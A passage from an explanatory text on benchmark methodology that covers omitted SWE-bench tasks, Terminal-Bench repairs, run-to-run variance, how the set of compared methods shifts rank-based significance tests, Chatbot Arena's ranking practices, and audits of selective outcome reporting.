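GPT-5 beats o3 even if it would have failed all 23 missing tasks and o3 would have solved them all. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.1 is not secure. GPT-5 had solved about 357 tasks and needed at least 16 of the missing 23 to stay ahead. At its usual success rate it would have solved about 17. (No whole number of tasks out of 477 rounds to 74.9%, so the score is probably an average over several runs.)

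The extremes are unlikely. Epoch AI found that 11 of the 16 tasks it excluded from its own tests had been solved in at least one publicly recorded run. It also calculated that leaving out all 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%, which implies that the model had solved about ten of them. This evidence is indirect because OpenAI excluded a different set of 23 tasks, but it suggests that tasks can be awkward to run without being unusually hard to solve.

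OpenAI explained that solutions to the 23 omitted tasks "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". This probably refers to the known correct solutions, in which case GPT-5's results did not affect which tasks were omitted. OpenAI listed the omitted tasks by name, so anyone with task-by-task results for Claude Opus 4.1 could calculate its score on the same 477. The two tests would still differ in other ways, because each company used its own setup and OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt urging it to verify its solutions thoroughly. Anthropic noted the 477-task subset in its announcement and has tested its later models on all 500 tasks.

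OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of problems that affected many more tasks than the 23 missing from GPT-5's score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark), had serious flaws in the tests or the task description. The company also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks, so the models had probably seen those tasks in training.

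### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, although its developers had reviewed the tasks extensively before release. They sorted the defects into three types, and some tasks had more than one:

- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the grading code disagreed.
- In 12, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website.
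- In 8, the container or its resource limits could stop a correct solution from working.

The repaired version is Terminal-Bench 2.1. After the repairs, the success rate on a task that asks for a program that works in two programming languages rose from 5% to 80%. The success rate on a typesetting task fell from 53% to 37%, because a broken container had left the grading code with nothing to compare answers against, and it had accepted wrong ones.

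Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on both versions. Some scores rose by as much as 12 points, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. The ranking changed little by the usual measure, Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. If *d* is the number of places an agent moves and there are *n* agents with no ties,

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ *d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

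The rank correlation was 0.958. With 19 agents, the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved by one or two places. None moved by more than three. The correlation is high partly because the agents' scores were already far apart. It is weak evidence of whether the first-placed agent is better than the second.

Time limits mattered more than the repairs in some comparisons. On version 2.1, more than half of all failed attempts ended in a timeout, and the share ranged from 18% with Google's harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, that gap closed and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points, so the harnesses differed mostly in speed rather than ability.

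The Terminal-Bench team has since recalibrated the benchmark using Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, it ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose settings that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors come from models that refuse a task or exceed their output limit. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still timed out on some tasks. It exceeded its output limit on others, though the team had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs.

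The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that models refused to do and two that the latest models always solved. Removing a task that every model solves lowers each model's number of successes equally, but removing one that only some models refuse favors those models. The version number now indicates how to treat old results. If the first digit changes, users must run the agents again; if the second changes, they need only regrade saved attempts; and if the third changes, the old scores still hold.

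### Comparison with ordinary run-to-run variation

An agent's score also varies between runs when there are no infrastructure errors. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models in two harnesses at two output randomness settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of each combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

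Scores varied between runs even with the model's randomness set to zero, because small rounding differences in the computation can change a word. In one pair of attempts, the model produced identical text for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then phrased its next step differently. One attempt searched a single file and later failed, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

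Such differences can be large on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software, one model scored between 0 and 0.679 in three attempts at the same task from the same starting point. Averaging over hundreds of tasks cancels most of this variation. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported a standard deviation of only 0.49 points over six runs on a smaller version of SWE-bench, although the set of tasks the agent solved changed considerably between runs.

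When single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so chance alone would often produce gaps of 2 or 3 points and occasionally more than 4. The 6-point effect of uncapped resources is larger, but Anthropic's 1.54-point effect on SWE-bench is less certain. If Claude's runs vary as much as those of the three open models, the difference has a standard error of about 1 point with ten attempts at each of 227 problems. Scores rose steadily with memory, which adds some support for the effect, but Anthropic gives no *p*-value for this experiment.

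Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs of each agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point one. By the same estimate, confirming GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 would have taken about 220 full runs of each model, even if both had attempted identical tasks.

More runs reduce this random variation but not the effect of a resource setting. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their setups. It also suggests spreading runs over several days, because its engineers have noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably as traffic slows the model's responses.

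## How the choice of models compared changes the ranking

With enough runs, researchers can establish which of two models has the higher average score on a benchmark. But many published rankings depend on how each model did against all the others in the comparison, so adding or removing one model can change which of two others ranks higher, even though their scores stay the same.

Adding models to a comparison can change which model has the highest win rate. In the earlier example of three models on arithmetic, translation and short questions, B has five wins and A has four. Suppose the researchers add two models that score between 80 and 89 on arithmetic and below 59 on the other two tasks. A (90) beats both new models on arithmetic, while B (78) loses to both. A and B both beat them on the other two tasks. A now has ten wins and B has nine.

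### Mean ranks and the usual test

Machine learning researchers often rank several methods on each of several data sets and average the ranks. If the worst method on a data set gets rank 1 and there are no ties, a method's rank there is 1 plus the number of methods it beats. Mean ranks and win rates therefore put the methods in the same order.

To decide which differences are more than chance, researchers commonly use two tests in turn. The Friedman test checks whether the mean ranks as a whole differ more than they would if all the methods were equally good. If they do, a post-hoc test compares the methods in pairs. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, examine the post-hoc test that most textbooks recommend. It declares methods A and B significantly different if

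|mean rank of A − mean rank of B| ≥ *z* × √(*m*(*m* + 1) / (6*n*)),

where *z* is a cut-off from the normal distribution that rises with the number of pairs. With five methods and the usual 5% significance level, it is 2.81.

Their main example has 20 data sets, and each method's accuracy takes only two values.

| Method | Accuracy on data sets 1–10 | Accuracy on data sets 11–20 | Rank on 1–10 | Rank on 11–20 | Mean rank |
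|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

Models A and B each win on ten data sets, by the same margin. When researchers compare only these two, every standard test gives *p* = 1, which means no evidence of a difference. When they add models C, D and E, the mean ranks of A and B differ by 1.5. The difference required for significance is 2.81 × √(5 × 6 / (6 × 20)) = 1.40, so B is significantly better than A under the mean-rank test.

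The extra methods change the ranking because they score between A and B on only half of the data sets. On data sets 1–10, all three score between A and B, so B finishes four places ahead. On data sets 11–20, none of them does, so A finishes one place ahead. On average, B finishes (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5 places ahead.

Extra methods can also hide a real difference. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 20 data sets on which B's scores averaged 1.5 standard deviations above A's, while C, D and E were far better than both. The sign test, which only counts how often B beats A, detected the difference between A and B 94% of the time, while the mean-ranks test detected it 4.6% of the time. The stronger methods almost never ranked between A and B, so they barely changed the difference in mean rank. But the difference required for significance is proportional to the square root of *m*(*m* + 1) / 6, which rises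 from 1 with two methods to 5 with five, so the required difference was √5, or about 2.2, times as large.

The formula also assumes that every ordering of the methods is equally likely on every data set. Researchers run the post-hoc test only after the Friedman test gives them reason to reject that assumption.

The problem also occurs with real methods. Benavoli and colleagues tested seven classifiers on 54 data sets, including naive Bayes, a simple method based on probabilities, and a refinement of it, hidden naive Bayes. When four methods are compared, the difference in mean rank divided by the square root in the formula has to reach 2.64 to be significant. For these two it was 3.06 when the other methods were a decision tree and another Bayesian classifier, and 2.46 when they were two kinds of decision tree. The two differed significantly in seven of the ten possible sets of four that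 include them both. Most results were stable, and only four of the 21 possible pairs were significant in some sets but not in others. Those four were close to the cut-off, as many contested improvements are.

### Adding weaker versions of a method

An anonymous reviewer gave Benavoli and colleagues an example of how this could happen in an ordinary paper. A researcher compares a new method and several weaker versions of it with an existing method, B. When B wins on a data set, it finishes only one place ahead of the new method. When the new method wins, its weaker versions may also beat B, leaving B several places behind.

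Suppose the new method and B each win on ten of 20 data sets, and the researcher includes three weaker versions of the new method. The new method ranks four places ahead of B when it wins and one place behind when it loses, so their mean ranks differ by 1.5, which again turns a tie into a significant lead. With two weaker versions, the difference would be 1, just short of the 1.08 needed for significance.

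In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) varied which models were compared, using published results on 108 data sets for time series classifiers, which sort sequences of measurements into categories. They simulated weakened versions of two classifiers, DrCIF and TS-CHIEF, by mixing each one's accuracies with those of a less accurate classifier. When the comparison included the weakened TS-CHIEF, the original TS-CHIEF ranked above the original DrCIF, and the difference was not significant. When they replaced the weakened TS-CHIEF with the weakened DrCIF, the original DrCIF ranked above the original TS-CHIEF, and the difference became significant.

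Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues found the same effect with real methods. When they replaced a weaker relative of the classifier InceptionTime with a weaker relative of DrCIF, DrCIF overtook InceptionTime and the difference became significant.

Researchers often include weaker versions of their method to show what each component contributes, and doing so can unintentionally improve the method's rank. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues show that the effect is easy to produce, but they do not measure how many published rankings depend on it.

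### Testing each pair separately

Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the scores of the two methods being compared. One is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which sorts the differences between their scores by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same method. For naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes it gives *p* = 0.0002, regardless of which other methods are in the study.

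The choice of models still matters if researchers correct for the number of tests, as they usually do. Comparing five methods in pairs takes ten tests. If all five were equally good and the tests were independent, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The common Holm correction prevents this by sorting the *k* *p*-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 / *k*, the next with 0.05 / (*k* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

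Suppose methods A and B differ with *p* = 0.02, which is significant if researchers test only that pair. Adding a method C makes three pairs. If C is far worse than both, its two comparisons have tiny *p*-values and are significant. Researchers then test A against B last, with a cut-off of 0.05, and the difference remains significant. If C performs about as well as A and B, its *p*-values might be 0.3 and 0.4. Researchers then test A against B first, with a cut-off of 0.017, and the difference is no longer significant.

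Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared four leading time series classifiers alongside every possible set of four others from a pool of 19, which gave 3,876 comparisons. The conclusions about the original four varied with the others included, and fell into four patterns that occurred in 123, 1,876, 680 and 1,197 comparisons. A researcher who wants to report that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best one could get that result by adding more methods to the comparison.

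Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose leaving out the correction for multiple comparisons. Their Multi-Comparison Matrix orders the methods by mean accuracy and shows three figures for each pair: the mean difference in accuracy, the number of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon *p*-value. Adding another method doesn't change these figures or the order of the existing methods, as long as the data sets stay the same. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues accept the additional false positives because they treat the *p*-value as a description of how the two sets of results differ, not as a prediction for new data. They also argue that a proper correction would have to count every variant the researchers tried and discarded, which is seldom feasible. Leaving out the correction makes results comparable between papers, but readers who pick out the few bold entries in a large matrix will still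 find some that are there by chance.

Missing scores can make even these pairwise figures depend on which other models are included. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues used only data sets with results for every classifier, which excluded four data sets where some classifiers had no published score. Under this complete-case rule, adding one method with missing scores can change the figures for every other pair. Comparing each pair on every data set where both have scores avoids this, but different pairs are then compared on different data sets. Pairwise results may also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking agrees with all of them.

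### The Bradley-Terry model

Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks hundreds of language models by users' votes. In each battle, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Most pairs of models are rarely or never compared, so the operators can't rank models by average win rate alone.

They use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength *β*ᵢ and assumes that

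Pr(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*β*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ)).

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and converts them into scores:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × *β*.

As with the Elo ratings on TabArena, a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss.

The formula can compare models that were never paired directly, because the odds multiply. If A beats B two times for every loss, and B beats C three times for every loss, A should beat C six times for every loss, or 86% of the time. If the votes follow this rule, removing a third model makes the scores of two others less precise but does not favour either of them. Even retiring models because of their low scores would then cause no bias, since the votes behind that decision stay on record. In Rubin's terms, the votes that the retired models never received are missing at random.

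Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices violated the assumptions of this model. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research division, Cohere Labs, a connection the paper discloses. The others came from universities and a non-profit institute. Cohere's language models compete on Arena, where its latest model ranked 19th at the time, according to the Canadian news outlet The Logic.

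The ranking assumes that battles connect all the models, at least indirectly. If two groups of models never meet, the votes can be used to rank models within each group but not to compare the groups. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models, restricting which pairs could meet, and four of the seven were ranked in the wrong place. They warn that retiring many models could split Arena's network in this way, but they do not show that this had happened.

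The ranking model also assumes that each model's strength stays constant. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two types of prompt, with users gradually moving from mostly type 1 to mostly type 2, and retired model D halfway through. The win rates they chose for the other three models against D explain the resulting ranking. The last two columns of the table simplify the simulation by assuming only type 1 prompts in the first half and only type 2 in the second.

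| Model | Wins against D, type 1 | Wins against D, type 2 | Record if D stays | Record if D leaves halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 20% | 55% | 90% |
| C | 70% | 10% | 40% | 70% |

Model A has the best record against model D if D stays in the comparison throughout. If D is retired halfway, models B and C keep their early wins and avoid later losses. In the full simulation, retiring D moved B and C up in the ranking and A and D down.

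The prompts on Arena did change, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The simulation shows how retiring models can distort the scores, but its win rates reverse far more sharply than those of most real models probably would, so measuring the actual distortion would require current votes on the retired models.

### How many models Arena had retired

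Arena had publicly listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of 243 public models, or 84%, as "silently deprecated", meaning that Arena had almost stopped showing them to users but had not announced it.

The count of 205 covers every public model that averaged ten or fewer battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025, so it seems to include some of the 47 listed models. Even if it includes all of them, 158 others were almost inactive but not listed. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and 87% to 89% of models with public weights. That difference is modest, and the complaint that retirements were not disclosed is better supported than the complaint that they affected open models more.

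### Choosing among private variants

Arena also let developers test unreleased models under false names and decide afterwards which to release. Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and identified many of the hidden models by asking each one who had trained it. They found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that one developer tested 27 variants and then published a model that took second place.

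A developer who publishes only the best of several variants benefits from chance as well as from real differences, just as with the best of *n* tuning trials. For closely matched models, the standard error of an Arena score is roughly

347 / √(number of votes),

or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 identical variants would therefore score about 14 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues use an approximation that gives 18 points, and Arena estimated 11 in its reply to the paper, so the two sides differ little on the effect of chance alone.

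The researchers and Arena disagree about how much real variants differ in score. The paper's summary puts the gain in the best score at about 100 points from testing ten variants, but its revised main text puts it at about 50 points from 20 variants. If scores follow a bell curve, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the second about 27. Arena objected that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily and did not use Arena data in the simulation. The objection is fair, and the 100-point figure is weak evidence of what any developer gained.

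Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on Arena itself. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. This is correct, but noise still raises the published score of a developer who can choose the higher result.

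New votes after release gradually remove this gain. If a score based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high, another 3,000 votes of equal weight should, on average, halve the error. The gain from real differences remains, because voters do prefer the chosen variant. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying it is "a positive thing" if testing helps developers adapt models to people's preferences.

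Once enough new votes are in, the published score can therefore accurately measure the published model, but it is less informative about which developer builds better models. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer with weaker models on average overtook a stronger competitor by testing several variants, while the competitor submitted only one.

A score also misleads readers if the model tested is not the one they can use. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that the Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was a version customized to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the public version as a separate entry.

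### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena disputed six of the paper's claims, none about the number of retired models, and promised to mark retired models explicitly. It denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed and that Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

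Arena's operators also had an interest in the dispute. Arena was becoming a company in spring 2025, and by late May it had reported more than 300 tests of unreleased models.

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations, and Arena's rules as of 2026 meet them only in part.

| Recommendation from Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers can withdraw private variants, and only they receive the results |
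| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list |

The list of retired models dates from June 2025, a month after LMArena published the policy behind it. That policy also introduced a "provisional" label for scores when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The label was to stay until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" label since September 2025. This label indicates possible selection but not how many variants the developer tried.

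In July 2025 the operators also began to give more weight to battles between models that rarely meet, partly because retired models can't collect new votes. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says that this weighting keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears. The weighting corrects for unequal numbers of battles but not for changes in the prompts. In the simulated example, B's wins against D would still all come from the first type of prompt, and giving those battles more weight could make the distortion worse.

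Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the operators began counting votes from a new type of battle, with longer and harder prompts and more programming. They found that these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same developer as the one used earlier in the conversation, and they adjusted the calculation for both biases. Models retired before the new battles began have no votes from these battles.

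Outsiders can check only part of this. In May 2025, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July of that year. In its 2026 policy, it says only that it releases a fraction of its data.

### Models left out for ordinary reasons

Most comparisons leave out some models without anyone trying to influence the result. One reason is that services stop offering old models. In May 2026, for example, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it would retire a group of models, including Microsoft's Phi-2, from its hosting service. Researchers who have a model's weights can still run it on their own machines. But if a company withdraws a closed model, researchers can only leave it out or copy its old scores, which may come from different test settings.

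Access terms exclude other models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of its policy, generally limits the leaderboard to models that are available to the public worldwide and come directly from their developers. This leaves out models available in only one country or only to selected customers. The policy also removes a model if its developer withdraws access within 30 days of launch. Readers can therefore try the models they see ranked, but the top-ranked model may not be the best in existence.

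Practical constraints also limit which models are compared. LMArena explained in 2025 that it could not add every model because each needs many votes, so it chose models based on apparent community interest. Its rules allowed it to retire a model once several developers offered better ones for the same price or less. Arena's *Models May Be Removed from Direct and Side by Side Mode*, a help page from April 2026, says that the company also removes models from some parts of the site to keep it running reliably.

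Leaving a model out of a comparison has the same effect on mean ranks whether a researcher removed it deliberately or its host shut it down. The models that disappear also tend to be older, less popular or more expensive than those that remain, so the set of models compared can shift in one direction without anyone intending it.

Researchers can check how much the choice of models matters without running new tests. For any two models, they can remove each of the others in turn and recalculate the ranking, which takes eight recalculations when ten models are compared. If the order of the two never changes, that order doesn't depend on any single one of the others. This check can't show how an untested model would have affected the ranking. Researchers can avoid that problem by comparing the two models' own scores on the same tasks, since an untested model can't affect that comparison.

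## What audits find when results are left out after being seen

To find results that researchers left out after seeing them, auditors need a separate record of what the researchers planned or ran. Some studies in medicine and the social sciences have such records. Machine learning researchers rarely file a plan, so most of the evidence about their papers is indirect.

### Trial protocols and published articles

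A medical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as survival, pain and side effects. Outcome reporting bias occurs when researchers selectively omit some of these outcomes or report them less fully. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) measured this bias using the protocols of 274 randomized trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, Denmark, approved in 1994 and 1995. Of these trials, 172 were never started, never finished or never published. The other 102 led to 122 journal articles, and the protocols and articles together listed 3,736 outcomes.

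An outcome counted as fully reported if the articles gave enough data to include it in a meta-analysis. In the median trial, 50% of the outcomes measuring benefit and 65% of those measuring harm were not fully reported. Of the trials that measured benefit, 71% had at least one benefit outcome with no published result.

Incomplete reporting biases the literature only if it depends on the results. Chan and colleagues therefore sorted each trial's outcomes by whether they were statistically significant and whether the articles reported them fully, and calculated

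odds ratio = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of significant outcomes reported fully and incompletely, and *c* and *d* are the same numbers for non-significant outcomes. A ratio of 1 means that significance made no difference. Across the trials, the ratio was 2.4 for benefits (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0) and 4.7 for harms (1.8 to 12.0). If researchers fully reported half of their non-significant outcomes, these ratios would mean that they fully reported about 71% of significant benefits and 82% of significant harms.

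Only 50 trials contributed to the first ratio and 18 to the second, because in the others every outcome fell into a single row or column of the table. The auditors also couldn't learn whether 22% of the benefit outcomes and 36% of the harm outcomes were significant. Few trialists gave them this information for unpublished outcomes, so the ratios are based mostly on outcomes that the articles reported at least in part, and are weaker evidence about outcomes that were left out entirely.

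The audit also covered primary outcomes, the ones a trial is mainly designed to test. Of the 82 trials that defined any, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy between protocol and article. In 26 trials the article demoted a primary outcome, and in 20 it omitted one. In 12 it promoted a lesser outcome to primary, and in 11 it introduced a primary outcome that was not in the protocol. The auditors used the latest approved version of each protocol, so changes that researchers had cleared with the ethics committee did not count as discrepancies.

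Asking the researchers was a poor substitute for reading the protocols. Of the 49 trialists who answered a questionnaire, 42 wrongly said they had no unreported outcomes. When the auditors sent lists of the missing outcomes, trialists explained the missing benefit outcomes of 23 trials. They cited lack of statistical significance for seven trials, lack of journal space for seven and lack of clinical importance for seven. Only those who cited significance admitted selecting outcomes by result, but researchers may well consider an outcome less important because its result was disappointing.

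A later audit, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues' *COMPare* (2019), checked new trials in five leading medical journals that had endorsed reporting standards. It found that 58 of 67 trials were misreported. The audit team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the articles left out 354 outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance and added 357 others without declaring them as new, or about five of each per trial. The practice had therefore continued in prominent journals, but these totals don't show whether the omitted results were less favourable than the added ones.

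### Survey experiments with questionnaires on file

Social scientists have a similar record in TESS (Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers propose experiments, and TESS runs them for free on representative samples of American adults. Each experimental condition is a different version of a survey, shown to a different group of participants. TESS makes the questionnaires public, so auditors can check whether the published papers report all the conditions and outcomes.

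In *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments* (2015), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits found that about 30% of papers reported fewer conditions than the questionnaire contained, about 60% reported fewer outcomes, and about 80% did at least one of the two. The same researchers' *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments* found omitted conditions in about 40% of papers and omitted outcomes in about 70%.

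Because TESS also publishes the data, the psychology auditors could calculate the results that the papers had omitted, which was not possible in the Danish audit. Reported effects were about twice as large as unreported ones and about three times as likely to be statistically significant. We can roughly estimate the resulting bias with the earlier formula for the error from missing scores, *m* × (*C* − *M*). If a study leaves out 40% of its effects and those average half the size of the reported ones, then *M* = *C* / 2 and the error is 0.4 × *C* / 2 = 0.2 × *C*. The true average is then 80% of the reported one.

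Some of these omissions may be innocent. A questionnaire lists everything the researchers asked, including items meant for a second paper or used only to check that participants were paying attention. Such items could explain many missing outcomes, but they explain less convincingly why the missing outcomes had smaller effects.

Published papers also can't reveal studies that researchers abandoned entirely. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits's *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) followed 221 TESS studies. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies with null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Much of the selection therefore happened before any journal editor saw a manuscript.

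### How a dropped condition produces a false positive

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used simulations to calculate how such freedom affects significance tests. The treatment had no effect in the simulated experiments, so a single planned test at the usual 5% level would give a false positive 5% of the time.

In the next set of simulations, the researcher had three conditions (low, medium and high) and could use all three or drop one. The researcher could compare any two conditions or test for a steady trend across all three. At least one of these tests was significant in 12.6% of the simulations.

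The trend test adds little because its estimate depends only on the difference between the high and low groups, so the researcher in effect has three chances to get a false positive. Three independent tests would give at least one false positive 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of the time, and the actual rate is a little lower because each pair of comparisons shares a group. If a paper reports only the pair with *p* below 0.05, readers see a single test and can't tell that there was a third group.

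Besides dropping a condition, a researcher in the simulation could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the results, and adjust for the participants' gender. A researcher who did all four could obtain a significant result 60.7% of the time.

The same thing can happen in a comparison of prediction methods, as Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023) showed in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*. They invented a method called AINET by combining the random forest with the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the influence of less useful variables. AINET looks sensible but had no expected advantage on the data they planned to use. They registered a protocol with 128 simulated settings and four competitors. When they ran it, AINET predicted almost exactly as well as the ordinary elastic net and no better than plain logistic regression.

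They then set out to make AINET look superior, in three steps:

- They changed how the data were generated, making most variables irrelevant and adding a curved effect. AINET now beat logistic regression in settings with few events per variable.
- They removed the elastic net, which was still about as good as AINET. A paper could justify this by pointing out that the comparison still included a simpler method, a more flexible one and a similar one.
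- They reported only the settings with few events per variable. A paper could cite the journal's page limit, or present AINET as a method designed for such data.

In the remaining results, AINET looked like an improvement over established methods. An honest researcher might give any of these excuses, and a reviewer who saw only the final version could not tell it from a planned comparison. The demonstration shows how little it takes to promote a useless method, but not how many researchers do this. Pawel, Kook and Reeve stress that researchers rarely do it maliciously, since they can easily convince themselves that a convenient choice was also the right one.

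### Machine learning for fluid equations

Most machine learning papers have no protocol or questionnaire to consult. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) is the largest attempt to work around this in one field. It reviews papers that use neural networks to solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as the velocity of a fluid change over space and time. Conventional programs already solve these equations, so the main attraction of a neural network is speed.

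McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers that compared a learned solver with a conventional one on speed or compute use. The learned solver did better in 76, did worse in four, and had similar or mixed results in two. McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the 76 favorable comparisons met two conditions for fairness. The solvers had to be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a conventional solver can also run faster by being less precise, and the conventional solver had to be an efficient one. Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) failed at least one condition, two may have, and 14 seemed fair.

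McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons using stronger conventional solvers, which won seven. A widely cited speedup of up to 1,000 times shrank to 7 times. In another comparison, a network went from 24 times faster than the conventional solver to ten times slower. McGreivy and Hakim also emailed every paper's authors and changed six of their own verdicts after reading the replies.

Researchers may compare their method with a weak competitor without having seen and left out the result of a strong one. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that choosing a good solver takes expertise that many machine learning researchers lack. In three papers, however, the abstract reported a comparison with a weaker competitor even though the paper contained a comparison with a stronger one.

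### Inferring what papers left out

McGreivy and Hakim looked for omitted results in a sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which learn to satisfy an equation directly. A PINN can take hours or days on a problem that a conventional solver finishes in seconds or minutes. Each paper's authors had run a conventional solver to check accuracy, so they had seen both running times and must have known that their method was slow.

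| | Papers that beat the conventional solver | PINN papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the group | 76 | 60 |
| Compare speed or cost in the abstract | 61 (80%) | 5 (8%) |
| Compare speed or cost anywhere | 76 (100%) | 7 (12%) |

McGreivy and Hakim conclude that researchers nearly always highlight a speed advantage and rarely report a disadvantage.

The contrast is weaker than it looks because the 76 papers were included only if they compared speed, which guaranteed the 100%. A paper with a fast method that never mentioned speed would have been left out. Among the papers that did compare speed, similar shares put the result in the abstract: 61 of 76 winners (80%) and five of seven PINN papers (71%). The more important finding is that 53 of the 60 PINN papers did not mention a disadvantage their authors had observed. Some authors may have thought it too well known to mention, but a newcomer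 to the field would still get the wrong impression.

Six papers in the review gave running times for only some of the equations they solved, which is close to dropping a condition from a results table. McGreivy and Hakim also read the abstracts of 232 papers that reported experimental results and cited the same well-known study. Of these abstracts, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. They describe all this as evidence of reporting bias but not proof.

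### Win rates in feature selection

Audits can also look for selection by checking whether new methods win more often than they plausibly should. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) did this for feature selection, the task of picking the most useful columns of a data set before training a model. Their paper, *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, covers 28 studies from 1994 to 2025, most of which introduced a new method. They measured the win rate as the share of data sets on which the new method beat every competitor in its study.

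| Period | Average data sets | Average competitors | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 3.4 | 2.6 | 100% |
| 2010s | 6.9 | 2.9 | 75.7% |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 68.5% |

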